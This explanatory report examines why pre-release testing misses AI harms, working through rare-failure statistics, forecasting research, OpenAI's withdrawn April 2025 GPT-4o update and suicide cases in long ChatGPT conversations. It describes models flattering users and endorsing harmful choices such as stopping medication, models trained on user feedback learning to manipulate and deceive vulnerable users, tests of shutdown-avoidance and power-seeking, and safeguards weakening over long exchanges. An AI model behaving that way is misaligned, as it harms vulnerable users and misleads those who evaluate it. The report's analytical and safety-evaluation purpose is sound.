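# Harms of AI models found only after release

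## How AI models are tested before release and why testing misses harms

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply to what people type. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test new models before releasing them to the public. These tests, run by people or software, are called pre-release evaluations. Some harms appear only after release, in production traffic, which is the real conversations and tasks that users bring to a model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model flattered its users. Developers use post-release monitoring to look for harms that the evaluations missed. They study production traffic, complaints and incidents to learn how a model behaves and how people use it.

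### The usual steps before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps the company took at the time before updating ChatGPT. Much of the work consists of offline evaluations, in which the developer runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, with no live users, and scores the answers. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Because the prompts stay the same, the developer can compare a new model with the last one and detect a decline in any skill the evaluations measure.

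Safety evaluations determine whether a model can be released. In 2025, OpenAI's evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. For its most advanced models, it added checks for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons.

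In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI uses both staff and outsiders for this. A good red team finds failures that no fixed list of prompts would reveal, but its findings don't show how common those failures are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming steers towards prompts that cause failures, so the failures it collects have no known relation to the failure rate among ordinary prompts.

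Expert testing is less formal. Experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". They can notice faults that no metric measures yet, but their impressions are hard to weigh against good test scores.

Ordinary users first meet the model in an A/B test, in which the company gives the new version to a small share of them and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. These measures work well for finding out what people dislike, but poorly for finding harms that people enjoy or that take months to build up.

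For large launches, the developer then publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's safety tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers have adopted such documents unevenly and that public reports of safety tests often lack detail, so outsiders frequently cannot tell what a developer tested.

### Four ways to miss a harm

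The simplest reason testing misses a harm is that nobody has written a test for it. When OpenAI shipped the April 2025 update, it had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Standard benchmarks can miss such harms too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) see no good benchmarks for how people come to trust and act on a model's answers.

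In other cases a test exists, but its prompts do not resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared the company's published test scores with production traffic. The test set consisted of real prompts that had drawn bad answers in the past, so it was closer to real use than most. Four successive models in the GPT-5 series passed every extremism prompt in the test, but in production they gave 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 extremist replies per 100,000. On violent wrongdoing, the test failure rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. In the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test gave the right direction 7 times, about as often as chance would. An automated grader supplied the production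 figures, and some of the extremism rates are based on very few cases, but the mismatch appears in many categories.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers often give a model fewer attempts, less computing time and weaker tools than later users will have, so the tests underestimate what the model can do in use.

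A developer can also see a warning and release the model anyway. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because the A/B test looked good. More test prompts would not have helped. Vadlamani and colleagues blame competition, which rewards companies for releasing quickly and beating rivals on existing benchmarks. They did not measure this effect, but their explanation fits a process in which some tests could not block a launch whatever they found.

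The remaining harms depend on conditions that do not exist until release. Attackers read a refusal, change their wording and try again. A person may talk to a chatbot every night for six months, and no test of single replies reproduces that. Other companies build the model into products its developer never saw. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs and find uses its makers did not intend, and they cite Tay, the chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. The last condition is the volume of use, for which one can calculate how much a test will miss.

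### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations and a tester runs n independent ones, each passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester therefore sees at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. A 95% chance of catching it requires about 300,000 prompts. The expected number of failures is the number of conversations multiplied by the failure rate, so a service that handles 10 million conversations a day will produce about 100 of these failures daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation to forecast failures from test results. Because the forecast depends on what counts as a failure, it works through three definitions,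 ranging from harmful answers alone to a broad class that includes any non-refusal and gibberish.

A model can pass every test conversation and still fail many times a day after release. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that it passes n test conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 passes with no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a day across 10 million conversations.

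| Independent tests | Chance of catching a 1-in-100,000 failure | 95% upper bound on the rate if none fails | Daily failures the bound still allows, at 10 million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tester draws prompts at random from the conversations users will actually have, that the draws are independent, that the grader recognises every failure, and that the failure rate stays the same after release. Real tests tend to violate all four assumptions. Test makers write prompts by hand or select difficult ones, so the failure rate in the test may be far higher than in use, or zero for a subject they didn't think to include. Many prompts are variations on the same idea, and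 a thousand variations on fifty ideas may provide little more information than one prompt for each idea. A grader that misses half the failures doubles the number of prompts needed, to 600,000 in the example. The failure rate can also change after release because users change.

Large samples of real conversations can also miss rare harms. At the highest extremism rate that Williams and colleagues measured, a tester would need to sample about 65,000 real replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance that it would appear is about 10%. An A/B test may well include enough conversations to contain a rare failure, but a company that counts only clicks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings will not see it.

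Most tests collect only one answer, or a few, to each prompt, although a model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any trick wording. When they took the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Part of the rise may be error by the automated judge that labelled the answers, since over 10,000 answers even a very low rate of false alarms would add some requests to the total. But the order of the models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking no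 worse than Qwen2.5-7B on one answer per request and worse after a thousand.

### Forecasting from small tests

If nobody can run enough tests, the tests developers can run may still provide more information than a count of failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict how bad the worst case would be in a much larger deployment, using a small test in which nothing goes wrong (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

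The forecast starts from the elicitation probability of each query, which is the chance that one randomly drawn answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse two queries in testing, although it would give the dangerous answer to one of them once in a thousand tries and to the other once in a billion. Counting failures treats the two alike. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula without the assumption that every conversation carries the same risk. Much of the total risk often comes from the few largest probabilities, so a forecast has to estimate those accurately.

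Jones and colleagues estimate them by ranking the test queries and measuring how the elicitation probability rises from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. They then extend that trend to the top 0.001%, roughly the worst query to expect among 100,000. To do this, they convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p), plot the scores against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend a straight line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line for a broad class of distributions.

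In the main experiment, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then measured how likely several Claude models were to reply to each query with a specific sentence of instructions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest likelihood among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have been far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and the simpler method's were too low 72%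 of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

In a second experiment, which involved no attackers, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product. They then asked Claude multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues caution that these answers may not match what a model does when it can write freely.

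This work narrows the gap in volume between testing and deployment, but its simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, while actual services handle billions of requests. More importantly, it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and it leaves out attackers who adapt. Later methods estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer samples but still rely on that assumption. Angell and colleagues need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, but they also find that harmless-looking rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues can estimate the probability of a rare failure with as few as 200 trials, but they use artificial prompts and state that their figures do not estimate how often the failure happens in deployment.

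### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3 and what it found

All these methods require someone to name the failure first, and OpenAI's early experience illustrates how hard that is. In June 2020 the company began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and later to Codex, which writes computer code. By then it had studied misuse for years, mostly influence operations, which are organised campaigns to spread misleading political content. For Codex it worried about malware. It built its rules and detection systems around those fears.

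OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a wide range of purposes. Its examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of the misuse, and had anticipated other kinds but underestimated their prevalence (the share of conversations or users in which a behaviour occurs).

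OpenAI expected people to misuse GPT-3 as they had in earlier influence campaigns, by producing long misleading articles, so it capped the length of the text the model could produce. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. It had also found that existing benchmarks often failed to reflect the misuse it saw. They were too narrow, measuring only gender bias about occupations, for example, or grouped all harms together as "toxicity", or used prompts in a style real users seldom adopt.

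OpenAI gave no rates of misuse and could describe only the cases it had caught. Nobody outside the company could say how much influence work went undetected. Still, OpenAI learned about the medical spam from its users' behaviour, after two years of research had directed its attention to other kinds of misuse.

### What monitoring draws on

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) sorts the evidence available after release into three kinds, and Ziosi and colleagues use the same three in their review of current practice.

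Usage data record which products contain a model and in which industries and countries companies use it. One source is the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses' use of AI. A few developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish anonymised statistics, but Ziosi and colleagues consider disclosure limited overall, and researchers often have to combine surveys and voluntary reports to learn where models are used.

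Application data record what happens inside a product through logs of conversations, logs of AI agents' actions, and users' feedback. A developer can use these data to measure how often a behaviour occurs, because it knows the total number of conversations. They are also the most private of the three types of data, and companies have no standard way of collecting them.

Incident data record harm that has already happened to someone. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes the main public collections. The AI Incident Database publishes reports that people submit, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gathers news headlines about AI from around the world. These collections cover many companies' systems, whereas a developer's own analysis covers only one company's. But reporting is voluntary and the total number of cases is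 unknown, so a hundred reports could reflect a hundred cases or a hundred thousand.

Investigators usually have to combine these sources to learn how far a harm extends. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that monitors preserve enough evidence to determine an incident's scope, frequency, duration and severity, and to trace the exchanges that led to it. It also recommends that they protect users' privacy by default, and acknowledges that the two goals are in tension.

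## The GPT-4o update that flattered users, April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI then made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. By April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update it had to withdraw.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected a fairly subtle change, according to its post-mortem of 2 May. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did post on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The Decoder, a news site, also reported that he admitted the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively, and promised a fix.

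OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman wrote that night that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying, as VentureBeat (2025) reported the next day. His reference to more than one update implies that the trouble had started before 24 April.

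OpenAI's first fix, late on Sunday, was a new system prompt, which a company can change without retraining the model. The software developer Simon Willison obtained the old and new wording from someone who had used a trick to extract it from the model. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", which were replaced with instructions to be direct and to avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery (Willison, 2025). OpenAI believed this quickly removed much of the harm, but published no measurement of the effect.

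The flattering version had been fully live for about three days when OpenAI began returning everyone to an earlier version of GPT-4o on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid adding new faults. Fortune reported that on Tuesday afternoon Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day.

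### What people saw

Users complained and posted screenshots on X and Reddit. One Reddit user described to ChatGPT a joke business selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and praised the user's grasp of production, safety and marketing, in a reply that Willison reproduced. Gerken reported for the BBC, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, that another user had told ChatGPT about a decision to stop taking medication. By the user's account, it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

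Screenshots like these are weak evidence of how often the model behaved this way. Many came from people trying to provoke it. In one widely shared example, a user who posts about AI risk posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and heard radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the person's strength. When an editor at The Verge entered the same text, ChatGPT gave a more measured reply. That single retry is also weak evidence, since answers vary between tries and OpenAI was changing the system prompt at the time.

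Giving a model flawed logic to see whether it objects is a sensible way to test for sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT users' experiences, found that some users did this, while others recognised the behaviour by its flattering words. But people who run such checks already suspect something, and someone who believes the praise has no reason to post a complaint. OpenAI could therefore learn from public complaints that the behaviour existed, but not how many people had taken bad advice.

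OpenAI found that the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI gave no figure in either of its statements for how many replies did so.

### How the training produced flattery

After a chat model's initial training on text, OpenAI trains it to imitate ideal replies written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

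The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

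A small example, with invented numbers, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the model can give a candid reply, which scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on user ratings, or a flattering one, which scores 0.6 and 0.9. Quality has a weight of 1 and ratings have a weight of w. The total rewards are then

candid: 0.8 + 0.5w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering reply wins when 0.4w is greater than 0.2, that is, when w is above 0.5. Below that weight, the ratings still count toward the total but don't change which reply wins.

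With the same numbers, two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose a developer adds two new signals, each with a weight of 0.3, and each scores the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering reply 0.9, as the ratings do. With either signal alone, the candid reply wins by 0.95 to 0.87, so a team that tests the changes one at a time would approve both. With both signals, the flattering reply wins by 1.14 to 1.10.

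How much a model's behaviour changes also depends on how hard the developer trains it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mathematically for the standard method of training on human preferences. In the paper's idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If there are only two replies, one of them flattering, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e raised to β times the difference in reward. The table applies this to the example, for a model that flatters in 10% of replies before training and a β of 10, which is again an invented figure.

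| Weight on ratings | Reward, candid | Reward, flattering | Flattering replies after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.275 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 45% |

Training reduces flattery when the reward gives ratings a low weight, but the same amount of training more than quadruples it when the weight is high, even though the two rewards differ by only 0.2.

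Shapira and colleagues prove a more general condition for real models, which choose among a vast number of replies. Sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreement with a user's false belief, increases on a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among replies that agree than among replies that correct the user. Here r is a reply's reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for reward. When training optimizes weakly, a developer can compare the average rewards of the two groups. When it optimizes strongly, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can dominate the average of e^(βr), so sycophancy can increase even if agreeing replies have lower rewards on average. The shift is close to zero where the model was already nearly certain to correct the user or to agree. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour drifted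 in every configuration.

They trace the bias in the reward to the people who compare replies. If raters favour replies that affirm their views, a reward learned from those comparisons will favour agreement too. This fits OpenAI's account well but doesn't prove it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the obvious experiment of retraining the model with each change removed in turn.

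OpenAI's explanation also changed during the week. On Monday one of its model designers, Aidan McLaughlin, attributed the behaviour to the system prompt used at launch. Willison initially suspected the prompt's "vibe" line, but later added that OpenAI had ruled it out. In its first official statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It first described a combination of changes in its post-mortem on Friday. It also said there that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

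### A risk that researchers and staff had raised

Five months before the update, Williams and Carroll (2024) described a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A test that averages over all users could easily miss this behavior. Nothing published about the April update suggests that GPT-4o singled people out in this way, and simulated users may be easier to game than real ones.

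OpenAI had trained on users' preferences well before April 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner and colleagues that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. According to people who worked on the model, early versions that relied heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

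The update added a reward based on thumbs-up feedback, but training had already drawn on what users liked for about a year, which makes the April failure look less like a freak accident.

### What each stage of review found

OpenAI's engineers produced many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. From these, OpenAI chose one known internally as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this in the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

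OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance and a model's tendency to mirror the user, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users or agreeing with them all the time.

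A test for sycophancy was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. An outside developer, Tim Duffy, released another, syco-bench, within days of the rollback, according to a second VentureBeat (2025) report.

HH did even better in the A/B test, where users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, four employees told the *Times*. OpenAI took this as evidence that the update was good for users, but the test measured users' approval, which the model had been partly trained to earn. If users reward flattery, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model, and adding more users to the test will not correct that bias.

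Length of use may also explain why testers liked a model that other users mocked within a weekend. Someone who compares two replies sees one compliment, which may well be pleasant, but over several days the same person sees that the model compliments every idea. OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Alternatively, most users may have kept liking the update while a vocal minority complained. OpenAI published nothing that would show which explanation is correct.

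The unfavourable evidence came from the expert testers. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that HH had felt off to the team. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

### Whether OpenAI missed the harm or overrode a warning

In its post-mortem, OpenAI acknowledged that launching despite the testers' unease "was the wrong call". But it said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

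The *Times* account is more critical of OpenAI. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, some staff had identified the fault by name before launch. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding in the review, but that would reflect poorly on the review. Both are also open to question, since OpenAI was describing its own mistake and the *Times* relied partly on anonymous employees. They agree that people noticed something wrong and that OpenAI released the update anyway.

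Willison reached much the same verdict from the post-mortem alone, saying OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. But the lack of a sycophancy evaluation made the testers easier to overrule, because they had only an impression to set against charts of user preference and daily return. A score showing a sharp rise in sycophancy would have given them comparable evidence.

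A test for sycophancy might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI could have used it only to track progress, as it mostly did with its tests for hallucination and deception. If the previous version was already sycophantic, comparing the new version with it would also have understated how far the new one departed from the Model Spec.

By several accounts, the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. It dated from late March and was known internally as GG, and Altman's remark about the last couple of updates covers it too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most conspicuous flattery but left a milder form in the default model. In March, before the April update (HH) existed, Altman and other leaders had received emails from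 people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails alerted the company to the behaviour, but the public outcry in April was about HH.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most consequential promise was to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when nobody could measure the problem precisely and the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts would have been enough to stop the April update. The rule still depends on someone's judgment about which doubts are serious, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI applies it.

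OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised better offline and A/B tests. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch. Volunteers can describe faults that rating buttons don't cover, but they are probably more sceptical and expert than the average user.

Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior at OpenAI, answered questions on Reddit after the rollback. VentureBeat reported that she considered system prompts too blunt to teach a model subtle behavior such as disagreeing gracefully, so OpenAI would rely more on training. She also said OpenAI was building finer measures of sycophancy, because a model has to be able to encourage someone without agreeing with everything.

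OpenAI promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. By January 2026 its release notes listed a change to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Such announcements help users and researchers trace a change in behaviour to its cause, which they had struggled to do in April 2025.

### Measuring sycophancy in GPT-5

The first published figures on sycophancy came with OpenAI's next major model, in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of messages that resembled those from real users and were likely to elicit sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast model that replaced it, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a fall of 64%, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.040.

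OpenAI also measured sycophancy in live use, with a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The company called these results preliminary.

In April, the A/B test measured what users liked and how often they came back. In August, OpenAI used the same kind of test to measure the flattery itself, so a model could no longer pass just by pleasing users. The offline and live figures agree fairly well, unlike many of the test scores and production rates that OpenAI later compared across the GPT-5 series.

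OpenAI did not publish the starting rate of sycophancy, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. It used the latest GPT-4o for comparison, not HH, so the figures don't measure how bad the April update was. OpenAI reported that human judges agreed with its hallucination grader 75% of the time, but it gave no such figure for sycophancy.

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. In the earlier example, this would subtract a penalty from the flattering reply's reward. With a weight of 1 on ratings, any penalty above 0.2 gives the candid reply the higher reward again. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction, designed to keep training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. But a model that learns to avoid a penalty may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the grader detects.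 If the tests rely on similar judgments, they will miss the same sycophancy that the grader misses.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had raised a related worry in April. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he argued that GPT-4o's sycophancy attracted attention because the model was so bad at it, and that skilful flattery would be harder to detect. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that GPT-5 produced less of the flattery that is easy to recognise.

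OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that emotional dependency was harder to measure, partly because it appeared to be rare. In April 2025 emotional reliance had been a research topic that played no part in release decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI added it to the evaluations it published for ChatGPT's default model.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users complained that the new model was cold and lacked the rapport and private language they had developed with GPT-4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users almost immediately. In October, Altman announced an upcoming version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted that.

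The commercial pressure that had favoured HH remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to the *Journal* article that Low reposted. One person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled that such signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily use. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback could not become too powerful, and that it balanced feedback against expert review and extensive testing. It has not published these weights, so outsiders cannot judge how much influence user feedback still has.

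On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said this was because newer models now offered the warmth and choice of personality that users had asked for, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. People briefed on the decision told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report reprinted by To Vima, that officials had also found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. OpenAI did not give this reason publicly. By then it faced 13 consolidated lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harms among ChatGPT users.

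Even 0.1% of users could amount to hundreds of thousands of people, the *Journal* noted. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the withdrawal, and some users credited GPT-4o with helping them through a crisis. Altman had said in October that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want. Business customers could keep GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI also continued to offer the model to outside developers for use in their own products.

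## Suicide, delusion and dependence in long ChatGPT conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in spring 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach". It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Another family had brought a similar suit against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, in autumn 2024.

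### The Raine case

Both sides accept that Adam discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but they disagree about how its replies affected him. His parents allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people close to him. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (2025), an Ars Technica article, reports that the lawsuit counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam. OpenAI answered in court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and denied that it caused his death. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

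Both counts could be correct. The 1,275 mentions presumably include the replies that urged him to get help, but a hundred such replies don't show what ChatGPT wrote in the rest. The conversations could also have made things worse even if he had a history of suicidal thoughts. Judging this requires reading the whole record, and even then cause will be hard to prove.

OpenAI had some warning before the Raines sued, including the users' emails to its leaders in March 2025. A few weeks before the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called these failures rare but gave no number. *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) treated the company's concessions as an admission of harm, though OpenAI had not gone that far. The article also doubted that the company would put safety ahead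 of profit.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a longer statement, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company had planned to wait until after its next major update, but wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises made it important to share more right away.

### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to respond with empathy and not to give instructions for self-harm. The models also direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, and classifiers (automated systems that label text) block replies that break the rules. In the August statement, OpenAI conceded that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly offer a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but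 many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The classifiers had also let some replies through because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

A chat model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. In a single-prompt test, the conversation is just one message from a stranger. After several hundred messages, it may include things the user has confided over weeks and a role the model has agreed to play, and the message that should trigger a safeguard is a small part of the conversation. OpenAI did not explain why safety training degrades in long conversations. One plausible reason is that developers train and test mostly on much shorter exchanges.

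The chance of at least one unsafe reply grows with the number of replies, by the same formula as for separate test queries. A single-reply test measures only the chance that the first reply is unsafe. A hypothetical model with a 0.1% chance of an unsafe first reply would pass 99.9% of such tests. If that rate never changed, 26% of conversations with 300 replies that carry this risk would contain at least one unsafe reply. If the rate were 0.1% for the first 100 replies, 0.5% for the next 100 and 2% for the last 100, the share would be 93%. Single-reply tests and tests of ten-message exchanges would give the same scores in both cases.

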